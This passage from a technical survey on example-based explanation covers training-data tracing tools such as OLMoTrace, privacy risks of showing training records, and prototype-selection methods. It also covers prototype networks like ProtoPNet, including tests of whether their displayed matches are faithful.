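Substitutes have a milder form of the same problem. The LDS measures how models with a given configuration respond to changes in the data, and Zhang and colleagues point out that it does not test whether the scores are right for a particular trained model. Even a substitute with the correct architecture reached an LDS of only 0.17 to 0.46. A consumer group with a good substitute could reasonably tell the applicant that models of this type, trained on these loans, tend to depend on C, but not that C affected the lender's actual decision. The group also could not measure its substitute's LDS, because that requires retraining the original model.

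### When the data is missing or too large

An outsider who can query the model but lacks its training data can collect other cases, submit them to the model and show which one with a different decision is closest to the case being explained. This explains the model's behaviour but doesn't trace it to the training data. An outsider who has a particular record can also try membership inference, which estimates from the model's outputs whether that record was in the training set. This often works because models tend to have a lower loss on cases they were trained on.

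Some developers publish all their training text, which creates the opposite problem of having far too much to score. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) instead searches the text for matching passages. It covers the OLMo language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The training data for the largest of these contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

OLMoTrace uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the training text in the alphabetical order of the text that follows it. For each token in a response, the program finds where the response text from that token onward would fall in the index. The longest match must start at one of the two neighbouring entries, so the program needs only one lookup per token instead of a scan of the whole corpus. It then discards any match that lies inside a longer one.

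Many of the remaining matches are common phrases. To find more distinctive ones, the program multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula. In a test on 98 conversations, with responses averaging 458 tokens, the search took about 4.5 seconds. The language model GPT-4o rated 55 per cent of the top five documents as relevant.

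Exact matching is easy to disrupt. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming variables breaks a copied piece of code into short fragments that many files share, so it found OLMoTrace ineffective on passages longer than 15 tokens. OLMoTrace's display can also mislead because it merges overlapping matches into one highlight, and *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) notes that the merged text may not occur anywhere in the corpus. That paper's variant, SimpleTrace, merges matches only if the combined text occurs in the corpus.

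Newer tools also search for text that is worded differently from the query. *InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) uses a language model to suggest synonyms and related terms, searches for combinations of them, and reranks the results by meaning. On a standard search benchmark, the extra terms raised the share of relevant documents the search could retrieve from 70 to 85 per cent, before the program narrowed the results. The first stage took a median of 33 seconds per query, compared with 0.4 seconds for BM25.

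### Why a textual match is not evidence of influence

OLMoTrace compares the response with the training text without using the model's weights, so it would return the same documents if a person had written the response. Like the search on raw inputs that always found D, it provides information about the data rather than the model.

A matching document may also have had no effect on the output. If a phrase occurs in 5,000 documents, OLMoTrace shows a random ten, and removing those ten would leave 4,990 others in the training data. The model may instead have learned a fact from paraphrases that the search can't find. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the documents as causes of the output, or even as supporting evidence for it.

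A keyword search can score well on a fact-tracing benchmark without measuring influence. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced the method of the same name, defines fact tracing as finding the training examples that cause a model to produce a fact, but the benchmark it uses scores methods on whether they find passages that state the fact.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. They measured how often one method's scores predicted which of two documents another method ranked higher, where guessing would be right half the time. On average, word-overlap scores predicted the rankings of gradient methods no more than about 65 per cent of the time. BM25, a word-overlap method, often responded to repeated instructions and prompt templates, while gradient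 methods grouped documents that called for similar behaviour. The comparison shows that word overlap is a poor substitute for gradient-based influence, though it doesn't establish which method is right.

Matches are still useful for checking whether a striking phrase is original, or for finding the source of a claim and reading it in context. A long, unusual passage that matches word for word is also good evidence of memorisation, even if it doesn't identify which copy the model learned from.

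### The privacy cost of showing real records

When the training data is available, showing it can harm the people it describes. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) studied a system that explains each prediction by showing the most influential training records. An attacker who already has someone's record can submit it and check whether the explanation includes it. If it does, the person was certainly in the training set, which could reveal, for example, that they were a patient at a particular hospital.

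The experiments used logistic regressions trained on up to 2,000 records. When the system showed five records per query, it returned 63 per cent of hospital patients, 21 per cent of people in an income dataset and 24 per cent of images in a dog-and-fish dataset as explanations of themselves.

Unusual records were often at greater risk. Children under ten made up 0.2 per cent of the patients, and the system revealed all of them. It also revealed 84 per cent of the few images containing birds. However, the rate for Black people in the income data was 16 per cent, below the average. The loan model is an extreme case, because every applicant sees C if the lender shows only the most influential loan.

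A second attack tries to recover the whole training set. After each new record appears, the attacker finds an input that the record would not influence and submits it, which forces the system to show a different record. The number of features limits how often this works. The attack recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 dog and fish images, which had 2,048 features each, but under 5 per cent of the income records (104 features) and hospital records (127 features). The models tested were small. The share of exposed records falls as the dataset grows, but slowly enough that the number of people exposed still rises.

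Other kinds of explanation leak information too. *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (2026) describes attacks on decision trees that stand in for a black-box model, and these trees can leak more information than the model they explain. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that search tools also make personal information in the training text easier to find.

The main technical remedy is differential privacy, which adds randomness so that no single record has much effect on what a system releases. In its basic form, it requires for every possible output that

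P(output, with the record in the data) ≤ e^ε × P(output, without it)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Training a model with differential privacy can protect its predictions, but it can't make displaying C safe. If the system can show C only when C is in the data, the right-hand side is zero and no ε satisfies the condition. Differential privacy also limits how much any one record can change the model, so there is less individual influence to explain.

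A developer could show public or generated cases instead of real training records, but these would not be the cases that shaped the model. The developer could also restrict real records to auditors who already have the right to see them. Shokri and colleagues conclude that example-based methods are useful but "cannot be considered safe".

### What EU disclosure rules provide

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. This requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027, according to the Spanish government's data portal (datos.gob.es, 2025). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per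 cent of global turnover or €15 million.

Providers use the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) to identify themselves and their model and to report the types of data and the overall size of the training set. The summary describes the collection as a whole, so a reader can't use it to retrieve a similar case or check whether a particular document was included. Zhang and colleagues cite the EU AI Act as one reason to assume that outsiders will have the training data, but outsiders would need the records themselves to train a substitute model.

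## Selecting prototypes to summarise a dataset or a trained model

Anyone with access to the records can also summarise them with a few real cases, called prototypes, that a reader can examine one by one. The methods for selecting prototypes leave the model unchanged, whereas some networks use prototypes to compute their predictions.

### Medoids

The medoid of a group is the member with the smallest total distance to the other members. It plays the part of an average but is always a real case. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, show why this matters for images. Averages of many handwritten digits come out blurred and alike, while single images stay sharp and show the different ways people write a digit. To choose several prototypes at once, the k-medoids method looks for the set S of k cases that minimises

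cost(S) = Σ (distance from case i to the nearest member of S), summed over all cases i.

Suppose we group the loan cases by the model's decision. The refused group is A, B and C, and B is its medoid because its total distance to the other two is 2, compared with 3 each for A and C. E is the medoid of the approved group for the same reason. If we group by recorded outcome instead, C joins D, E and F. D and E then tie at a total distance of 5, and A and B tie in the other group.

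B is typical of what the model refuses, and E is typical of what it approves. The second grouping describes how the loans turned out, so it does not depend on the model.

### MMD-critic

In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue that prototypes alone rarely convey a complicated dataset, and that people also need to see examples the prototypes fail to capture. Their method, MMD-critic, selects both kinds of example.

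It needs a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two cases are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 with distance. A larger γ makes it fall faster. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then measures how far a set S of m prototypes is from matching the distribution of all n cases:

MMD² = (1/n²) ΣΣ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) ΣΣ k(xᵢ, s) + (1/m²) ΣΣ k(s, s′)

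Here xᵢ and xⱼ run over the data, and s and s′ over the prototypes. The first term doesn't depend on the choice of prototypes. The second rewards prototypes that resemble many cases, and the third penalises prototypes that resemble one another.

There are about 10²³ ways to choose 10 cases from 1,000, so trying every possible set is impractical. MMD-critic instead uses a greedy search, which adds the case that improves the match most, keeps it, and repeats until there are enough prototypes. On the loan data, using only x and γ = 0.5, B and E tie as the best first choice, and whichever is chosen first, the other is chosen second.

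The criticisms come from the witness function, which compares the data and the prototypes at a single point:

f(x) = (1/n) Σ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ k(x, s)

The value is positive when the prototypes under-represent the cases around x and negative when they over-represent them. MMD-critic picks as criticisms the cases where f is farthest from zero, with an extra term that favours criticisms unlike each other.

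With B and E as prototypes, the witness function f is within 0.013 of zero at all four remaining loans, so none of them is a criticism. C's value of x is unremarkable. Kim and colleagues also use a version of the kernel that is zero whenever two cases have different labels. With recorded outcomes as labels, greedy selection takes E and then either A or B. The value of f is then 0.19 at C and within 0.04 of zero at every other unselected loan, so C is a criticism of this summary of the outcomes. If the labels are the model's decisions, the prototypes summarise the model instead, and C is not a criticism because it is an ordinary case among the model's refusals.

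### Do criticisms help people?

Kim and colleagues ran a pilot study, and Jitkrittum (2017) reproduces their account of it in a seminar talk of the same title. Four men sorted photographs of animals into groups, such as red fox and kit fox. Each question offered six groups, which the men had to learn from the images supplied. Each man answered 21 questions, three of them for practice.

| Images shown for each group | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
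|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random sample of the same size | 55% | 1.31 |
| All the images | 56% | 1.86 |

Choosing the images carefully seems to have helped a good deal. The evidence that criticisms helped is much weaker, because the standard deviations in the top two rows were 20 and 41 percentage points, and participants took longer when they saw criticisms. Kim and colleagues called the results preliminary and planned a larger study. The task tested whether people understood the groups of photographs, not whether they could predict what a classifier would do with them.

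### ProtoSelect: covering the data

Bien and Tibshirani's method, now usually called ProtoSelect, draws a ball of fixed radius around each candidate prototype. A good set of balls covers the cases of the prototype's own class, avoids cases of other classes, and is small. The method minimises

(cases left uncovered) + (times a ball covers a case of another class) + λ × (number of prototypes).

Finding the best set is a version of the set cover problem, which has no known efficient exact algorithm, so ProtoSelect also chooses prototypes greedily. With λ = 1/n, the last term does little more than break ties.

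With a radius of 1.5, if the loans are grouped by the model's decision, B covers all the refusals and E covers all the approvals. If they are grouped by outcome, E is the first prototype and A is the second. A is chosen over B because B's ball would also wrongly cover C. C gets no prototype because its ball would cover one uncovered loan, C itself, and wrongly cover another, B.

ProtoSelect automatically chooses more prototypes for classes that vary more. Bien and Tibshirani applied it to 7,291 postal-code digits, and it kept 493 of the 1,194 zeros but only 7 of the 1,005 ones, because people write ones in much the same way. The first prototype it chose was a one that covered 986 of the ones. When they classified new digits by the nearest prototype, 2.49 per cent were wrong, compared with 3.09 per cent when they used the whole training set. They acknowledge that they chose the radius using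 test errors, so the 2.49 per cent is somewhat optimistic.

That result took 3,372 prototypes, too many for anyone to read. After the first 458, each new prototype covered only itself. Setting λ above 1 would have excluded these but raised the error rate.

Accuracy is an imperfect measure of a summary. B and C reproduce all six recorded loan outcomes by the nearest-case rule, more than B and E do, but they show little of what most loans look like. Bien and Tibshirani point out that older methods for shrinking a dataset tend to keep cases like these, on the boundary between classes, whereas their method keeps cases from the middle of a class.

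### ProtoDash: weighted prototypes

MMD-critic gives all its prototypes equal weight, even if one stands for thousands of cases and another for ten. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, give each prototype a weight w that can't be negative, and maximise

wᵀμ − ½ wᵀKw,

where μ lists each candidate's average similarity to the data, and K the candidates' similarities to each other. Negative weights might fit better, but it is hard to say what a prototype that counts against the data would mean.

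At each step, ProtoDash adds the candidate with the largest value of μ − Kw, which is its similarity to the data minus what the current prototypes account for, and then recalculates all the weights. On the loan data, with the outcome-based kernel and three prototypes, it picks E with a weight of 0.37, B (tied with A) with 0.27, and C with 0.19. Gurumoorthy and colleagues describe criticisms as the cases farthest from the prototypes or with the least weight, so a criticism such as C can appear at the bottom of the same list as E and B.

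ProtoDash can also choose prototypes from one dataset to represent another. In one experiment, it picked 200 prototypes from 1,500 handwritten digits to match a separate test set. When the test set contained only one digit, ProtoDash picked almost only that digit, while k-medoids and MMD-critic kept the same mixture of digits. With a balanced test set, k-medoids classified slightly better than ProtoDash.

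In another experiment, it selected the ordinary customers of a retailer who best represented the members of its loyalty scheme. Of the 100 with the highest weights, 83 joined the scheme the following year. The prototypes as a group were also very frequent visitors and high spenders, so a simpler rule might have found many of them too. In a set of health questionnaires, prototypes from the early childhood questionnaire best matched the income questionnaire. Gurumoorthy and colleagues read this as support for an effect of childhood on income, but a match between two sets of answers can't establish such an effect.

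### From a summary of the data to an explanation of the model

None of these algorithms requires a model. Seldon's *Algorithm Overview*, the documentation for the Alibi library, lists even class labels as optional for ProtoSelect, which otherwise requires only a meaningful distance measure. Whether the prototypes explain the dataset or a trained model depends on the input. The table shows the results for the loans.

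| Method | Grouped by the model's decision | Grouped by recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Medoids | B and E | A or B, and D or E |
| MMD-critic, γ = 0.5 | B and E; no clear criticism | A or B, and E; C as criticism |
| ProtoSelect, radius 1.5 | B and E | A and E; C left uncovered |

The simplest way to make prototypes reflect the model is to replace the labels with its predictions, which requires only black-box access. If the sign of θ were reversed, B would correctly become the typical approval and E the typical refusal. But any model that refused A, B and C and approved the rest would have the same prototypes, however it computed those predictions. Poché and colleagues also describe choosing prototypes and criticisms from the data first, then looking for weaknesses in the model's predictions on them. In the loan example, this would reveal that the model refused C when it should have approved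 it. They also mention M-PEER, which uses both the training data and the model's outputs to choose prototypes for models that predict a number.

Measuring distance between embeddings makes the selection of prototypes depend more on the model, but requires white-box access. DEEL's *MMDCritic*, documentation for the software library Xplique, describes how to run the method on a chosen layer of a network. The embeddings must come from the model being explained. Kim and colleagues used embeddings from an image network to choose photographs of dogs. This gave a better summary of the photographs, but they were not explaining a particular classifier.

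All these explanations are mainly global, and they are post-hoc when they concern a trained model. A program can also use them locally by showing the prototype nearest to a query. For the applicant with x = 1.2, the nearest prototype is E. D is not a prototype, but it is closer to the applicant, and its score of 0.36 is also closer to the applicant's 0.43 than E's 0.71 is. The applicant can learn from the prototype which group they belong to, but it can make a fairly narrow approval look safer than it was.

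### Prototypes for tree ensembles

The share of trees in which two cases reach the same leaf can measure their similarity in a random forest, which has no embedding in the usual sense. To test how much this helps, Yampolsky and colleagues chose k-medoids prototypes on five datasets, classified new cases by the nearest prototype, and scored the results with F1, a measure of accuracy that allows for classes of different sizes. The average was 0.68 with ordinary distance and 0.78 with both the basic leaf-sharing measure and their refined version, so using leaf-sharing mattered far more than which version they used. The gain was largest on investment funds, from 0.33 to about 0.56, and negligible on handwritten fours and nines, where ordinary distance already gave 0.98.

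Yampolsky and colleagues also use leaf-sharing in the witness function to find criticisms. They look only for the largest positive values, which excludes cases that the prototypes over-represent. In the fund data, three prototypes were at the centres of the three main clusters, and the criticisms identified a group of growth funds that the forest placed nearer to the other categories.

Most of these methods leave the number of prototypes to the user, but A-PETE chooses it automatically. It adds medoids greedily and stops when the improvement from the newest medoid is within a set percentage, normally 5 per cent, of the improvement from the previous one. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2024) compared A-PETE with SM-A, an earlier method that they allowed up to 20 prototypes. The table gives the accuracy of the nearest-prototype rule, with the number of prototypes in brackets.

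| Dataset | Random forest | SM-A | A-PETE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.93 | 0.92 (8) | 0.92 (7) |
| Diabetes | 0.73 | 0.74 (3) | 0.73 (5) |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.66 | 0.30 (20) | 0.32 (23) |
| RHC (hospital patients) | 0.75 | 0.74 (12) | 0.73 (9) |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 0.99 | 0.97 (14) | 0.97 (19) |
| Guitars and mandolins | 0.69 | 0.70 (16) | 0.70 (6) |

On five of the six datasets, fewer than 20 prototypes, all of them real cases, came close to the accuracy of a forest of 1,000 trees. On COMPAS, the prototypes' accuracy was 0.32, well below random guessing between two classes, so having too few prototypes is unlikely to be the whole reason for the poor result.

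Prototypes can match the forest's accuracy without making the same decisions. On the diabetes data, the forest and A-PETE's prototypes each classify 73 per cent of patients correctly, but they would disagree on 54 per cent of patients if they were wrong about different ones. Evaluating the prototypes as an explanation of the forest therefore requires measuring how often the two agree.

There is better evidence that prototypes help people predict a tree ensemble's output. *Tree Space Prototypes* (Tan, Soloviev and colleagues, 2020), which introduced SM-A, reports a user study in which people did this better with prototypes than with Shapley values, a popular way of scoring each feature's contribution. Unlike the animal study, this one tested people's understanding of a model.

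### Which parts of a prototype matter

A patient's record may have dozens of entries, and showing a similar patient doesn't tell the reader which entries to compare. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2025), in *This part looks alike this*, highlight the features that matter to the model's predictions for both cases. They score each feature's importance for the query and for its nearest prototype, square the scores and scale them to add up to 1. They then multiply the two results for each feature and keep the features whose product is above average. In an example about apple quality, this reduces seven features to size, sweetness and ripeness.

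Squaring removes the sign, so a feature that counted for one case and against the other can still appear as something they share. A reader would also need the signs to avoid misreading it.

Karolczak and Stefanowski also add feature importance to the formula that selects the prototypes. Accuracy rose in all 18 comparisons, which covered three selection methods on six datasets. Some of the gains are hard to interpret because the starting accuracy was so low. Unmodified A-PETE scored 0.43 on diabetes data in these experiments, against 0.73 in the 2024 paper. A method that gives every class the same number of prototypes improved from 0.74 to 0.77 on the same data. The experiments measured accuracy and which features the method highlighted, so the paper's claim that the change improves users' comprehension still needs a test with users.

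### The kernel, the number of prototypes and rare groups

The width of the kernel can change the prototypes completely. With γ = 0.01, all the loans look similar, and greedy selection on x alone picks C and D, the two cases nearest the overall average. B and E would give an MMD² about one-fortieth as large, but the greedy method chooses C or D first and can't replace it later.

Greedy selection is guaranteed to achieve at least 63 per cent of the best possible score only if the kernel meets certain conditions. In the version Jitkrittum sets out, the similarity between any two different cases must be at most 1/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3) of a case's similarity to itself. That is 1/273 for the six loans, and about one in a billion for 1,000 cases. DEEL's documentation recommends the Gaussian kernel as meeting this requirement, but it does so only when it is narrow enough to give nearly all pairs a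 similarity close to zero. Greedy selection often works well without the guarantee. ProtoDash accepts any symmetric positive definite kernel, but its guarantee is weaker. Gurumoorthy and colleagues chose the kernel width by cross-validation, testing several widths on held-out data.

A common rule for choosing the number of prototypes is to stop when another one adds little. Gurumoorthy and colleagues stopped at 10 for each health questionnaire, 200 for the digits and about 1.5 million for the retailer. The retailer's prototypes are a training set for another model, not something to show a person. A-PETE's rule has a different weakness, because it compares each improvement only with the previous one. Three equally large and compact groups would produce equal improvements, so the method would stop after two prototypes and leave the third group without one.

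Any of these rules can easily miss small groups, because a prototype that represents only a few cases barely improves the overall objective. ProtoSelect can also leave out a group whose members each have too many cases of another class nearby. In Bien and Tibshirani's protein data, whole branches of related proteins received no prototype for this reason.

Criticisms only partly solve this problem. The witness function at a point can't exceed the average similarity of the data to that point, so it can reach only about 0.01 for a distinct group that makes up 1 per cent of the data. For the four children among Koh and Liang's 20,000 hospital patients, it could reach only 0.0002, even with a kernel that treated them as unlike everyone else. Yet these children were by far the most influential cases for one of the model's mistakes. The term that favours varied criticisms may help, but a developer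 who already knows which groups matter can do better by choosing prototypes separately within each group.

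## Models that classify by comparison with learned prototypes

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, short for "prototypical part network", for recognising bird species and car models. Its prototypes are parts of images, such as a head or a wing. They belong to the classifier itself, unlike the prototypes that MMD-critic, ProtoSelect and ProtoDash choose.

### From image patches to class scores

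ProtoPNet begins with the layers of an ordinary image network, called the backbone. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the backbone outputs a 7 by 7 grid of vectors, all of them either 128, 256 or 512 numbers long. Each vector is the embedding of one patch of the photograph. The prototypes are vectors of the same length, with ten for each of the 200 bird species, or 2,000 in all.

The network measures the squared distance d² from each prototype to all 49 patch vectors and converts it into a similarity:

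similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the result finite when the match is perfect. With ε = 0.0001, the formula gives these values:

| Squared distance d² | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

Close matches therefore add much more to the score than distant ones. One patch at a squared distance of 0.01 from its prototype adds more than six patches at a squared distance of 1 do together.

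For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities. A wing therefore counts wherever it appears in the picture, but a second wing adds nothing. The score for class k is a weighted sum over all the prototypes:

score(k) = Σ w(k, j) × similarity to prototype j

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker has a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype of that species, and its wing has a similarity of 4.392 to another. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Many later networks keep this structure, which *Beyond L₂* (2026) defines for similarity measures in general.

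We can build a small version for the loans by treating each case as a single patch and x as its embedding. B is the prototype for refusal and E the prototype for approval, each with a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the other. The applicant with x = 1.2 is at a squared distance of 0.64 from E and 10.24 from B, which gives similarities of 0.94 and 0.09. The scores are 0.89 for approval and −0.38 for refusal. This classifier makes the same decisions on the six loans as the original model. But here E accounts for nearly all of the approval score, and the calculation doesn't use D, the applicant's nearest neighbour.

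### The three training stages

In the first stage, gradient descent adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together. The class weights stay fixed at 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for every other class. The loss has three parts:

loss = classification loss + λ₁ × cluster cost + λ₂ × separation cost

The cluster cost is low when every training image has a patch close to a prototype of its own class. The separation cost is low when each image's patches are far from the prototypes of other classes.

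The second stage is projection, which replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from the training images of its class. Before this step, a prototype is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any picture. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier network that used a decoder to draw its prototypes, but the drawings were unrealistic when the network was trained on natural photographs. After projection, every prototype is the embedding of a patch in a known training image, so a program can display that patch.

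Projection also changes the classifier. Suppose training had put the approval prototype for the loans at x = 1.7. The nearest loan that went well is E, at x = 2, so projection moves the prototype there. The applicant's similarity to it drops from 1.61 to 0.94, which is still enough for approval. But the decision boundary, halfway between the two prototypes, moves from −0.15 to 0, so an applicant with x = −0.1 would now be refused.

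Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays correct after projection if the prototypes move only a little and the predicted class's score is far enough ahead of the others. With ten prototypes per class, their theorem requires a lead of at least about 14, which is over twice what the woodpecker's head contributed. The proof also assumes that prototypes have no effect on the scores of other classes. In practice, a developer has to measure accuracy again after projection.

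The third stage fits the class weights while the backbone and prototypes stay fixed. A penalty pushes the weights for other classes from −0.5 towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning such as "this is a sparrow because it doesn't have a woodpecker's head". Solving this convex problem improves accuracy further. The developer can repeat the three stages several times.

### One model, two scopes

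ProtoPNet can give a local explanation for a single image by listing the prototypes that responded, the region that matched each one, and the points each added to the class score, which is exactly the sum of these points. The complete set of prototypes and weights is a global explanation, because the network uses the same set for every image. A developer can check it for prototypes that show background, such as branches or sky, instead of birds. Chen and colleagues found that the nearest training patches to a background prototype usually come from several different classes, and a program can use this to remove such prototypes automatically.

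Few people would read through 2,000 prototypes, however. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, arrange them in a decision tree called ProtoTree. Each branching point holds one prototype, and the image goes to the right with probability

P(right) = exp(−d),

where d is the distance from the prototype to the closest patch. A distance of 0.1 gives a probability of 0.90, and a distance of 1 gives 0.37. During training, every image follows both branches, and the prediction is an average over all the end points, weighted by the probability of reaching each one. After training, the image can follow a single path without any loss of accuracy. Projection takes place once, at the end.

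Nauta and colleagues also prune end points that barely favour any class. About 200 prototypes remain for the 200 bird species, and an image passes through eight of them on average. The whole tree, which is small enough to print, is the global explanation, and the path of one image is the local explanation. For example, the tree identifies a scarlet tanager by a red chest, a black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye. An absent feature is awkward to explain with an example, because the viewer sees a picture of a stripe that the bird doesn't have.

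### Later variants and their accuracy

*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 papers on these networks, 42 of them about images. Many of the variants address a particular weakness of ProtoPNet.

| Variant | Main change | Intended benefit |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPShare, ProtoPool | Classes share prototypes | Fewer duplicates |
| TesNet | Each class has its own subspace of the embedding | Less overlap between prototypes |
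| Deformable ProtoPNet | Parts of a prototype can shift position | Better matches when the pose varies |
| PIP-Net | Training favours consistent patches and few prototypes | Clearer parts, and no decision when nothing matches |
| ProtoConcepts | Several patches illustrate each prototype | Less doubt about what a prototype means |
| LucidPPN | Colour is separate from shape and texture | Shows whether colour caused the match |

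In Chen and colleagues' tests on photographs cropped to the bird, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same backbone with an ordinary classifier. The largest gap was with ResNet-152, at 78.0 against 81.5 per cent. With the older VGG-19, ProtoPNet did better, at 78.0 against 75.1 per cent. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8 per cent but tripled the number of prototypes to inspect. Accuracy was lower on uncropped photographs, where three single networks scored between 72.7 and 75.7 per cent.

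Elhadri and colleagues still list uncompetitive accuracy among the reasons people seldom use these models. The loss of accuracy can be much larger when the design doesn't suit the data. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) reports 93.7 per cent accuracy for a standard network on a synthetic digit task and only 68.5 per cent for an ordinary prototype network. Giving each input channel its own prototypes raised the prototype network's accuracy to 97.8 per cent, though the task favoured that design because its labels depended on individual channels.

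*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) presents a network of the same name that was consistently more accurate than the corresponding plain networks in tests on five image datasets, with backbones of various designs and sizes. Each class has a few prototypes, which are directions that stay fixed during training and are all at right angles to one another. The backbone learns to produce embeddings that line up with them. At each position in the image, the prototypes' activations must sum to 1, which tends to make different prototypes respond to different parts. Training takes one stage and uses only the ordinary classification loss.

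OPAL achieves this partly by leaving out projection. Its prototypes are not patches of training images, and its explanations highlight regions of the query. To show a past example, a developer would have to search the training images for strong responses to the same prototype. The result is therefore good evidence that a network can classify images by their parts without losing accuracy, but not that it can do so while comparing those parts with real training patches.

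### Is the displayed match the real reason?

In ProtoPNet, the step from similarities to class scores is faithful by construction, because the explanation lists the numbers that the network added up. The step from a similarity to a pair of pictures is weaker, because a viewer who sees two matching heads will assume that the network compared heads using features a person would notice, and that assumption may be wrong.

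Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested this assumption by adding faint noise to bird photographs, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range. They aimed to make a prototype match an unrelated part of the bird, such as a head prototype matching the stomach. They counted a photograph as a success if the noise moved the match for any of its five most similar prototypes. Using 200 correctly classified photographs, they succeeded with 99.5 per cent for a ProtoPNet based on ResNet-18 and 93.0 per cent for one based on ResNet-34.

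Hoffmann and colleagues' other experiment tested JPEG compression, which, unlike noise designed to fool a network, occurs in ordinary photographs. They heavily compressed the training images of 100 randomly chosen species and left those of the other 100 unchanged, as might happen when images come from different sources. The networks learned to use the barely visible compression marks as clues. With ResNet-34, accuracy was 82.1 per cent on test images compressed in the same way, but only 46.1 per cent on the original test images. The explanations still showed matching bird parts and gave no sign of the compression.

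Prototypes can expose a shortcut if people can see it. Elhadri and colleagues describe a PIP-Net for skin lesions with a prototype that showed coloured patches, which appeared only in images of benign lesions. A doctor could immediately see that relying on the patches is a mistake, but could not see the compression marks.

The repairs for these two problems reduced accuracy by very different amounts. Training on images with adversarial noise reduced the success rate of the noise attack to 34 per cent for ResNet-18 and 27 per cent for ResNet-34. It also reduced their accuracy by about 20 points, from 75.8 to 56.3 per cent and from 79.6 to 58.8 per cent respectively. For the compression problem, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed training images at random, regardless of species. Accuracy on the original test images was 77.7 per cent with ResNet-34, less than two points below normal training.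 The similarities also became much more stable, though not completely so. This repair requires knowing about the shortcut in advance.

#### Does the box show the right place?

The position of the match is also uncertain. Each patch vector comes from a late layer of the backbone and can depend on pixels far outside the box that the explanation draws. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured this on the bird test set. For the most similar prototype in each image, they changed only the pixels outside the box, to reduce the similarity as much as possible. If the similarity depended only on pixels inside the box, it would not change.

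They also tried two repairs. One covers random rectangles in half of the training images with grey or noise. The other processes each image twice, the second time with everything outside the box hidden, and penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. The table shows the original networks and the best repaired version of each, all based on ResNet-34. "Box shift" is the percentage by which the old and new boxes fail to overlap.

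| Network | Box shift (%) | Similarity lost (%) | Accuracy before change (%) | Accuracy after change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| ProtoPNet, repaired | 8.5 | 1.7 | 76.5 | 74.0 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| TesNet, repaired | 9.0 | 0.1 | 82.6 | 81.5 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| ProtoPool, repaired | 30.0 | 8.4 | 81.2 | 77.4 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 82.5 | 70.4 |
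| ProtoTree, repaired | 20.7 | 1.7 | 82.9 | 78.0 |

ProtoPNet lost almost a quarter of its highest similarity when parts of the image that the explanation had not marked were changed. The repairs worked well for ProtoPNet and TesNet but barely helped ProtoPool. None of the chosen versions lost accuracy on the unmodified images. Covering random rectangles produced much of the improvement on its own, cutting ProtoPNet's loss of similarity to 5.0 per cent and raising its accuracy to 78.6 per cent. It takes hardly any extra computation, whereas processing images twice made training take about 40 per cent longer.

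OPAL's design does not rule out this problem. Carretero and colleagues call the highlighted patch the exact evidence for a prototype's contribution, because the score comes from one grid position. But that position's vector also comes from a deep convolutional network, so the patch would need the same test.

#### Can people use the matches?

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each to test whether visual explanations help people judge a model's predictions. They evaluated ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two methods that highlight image regions with heatmaps. They left species names out of the bird studies, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

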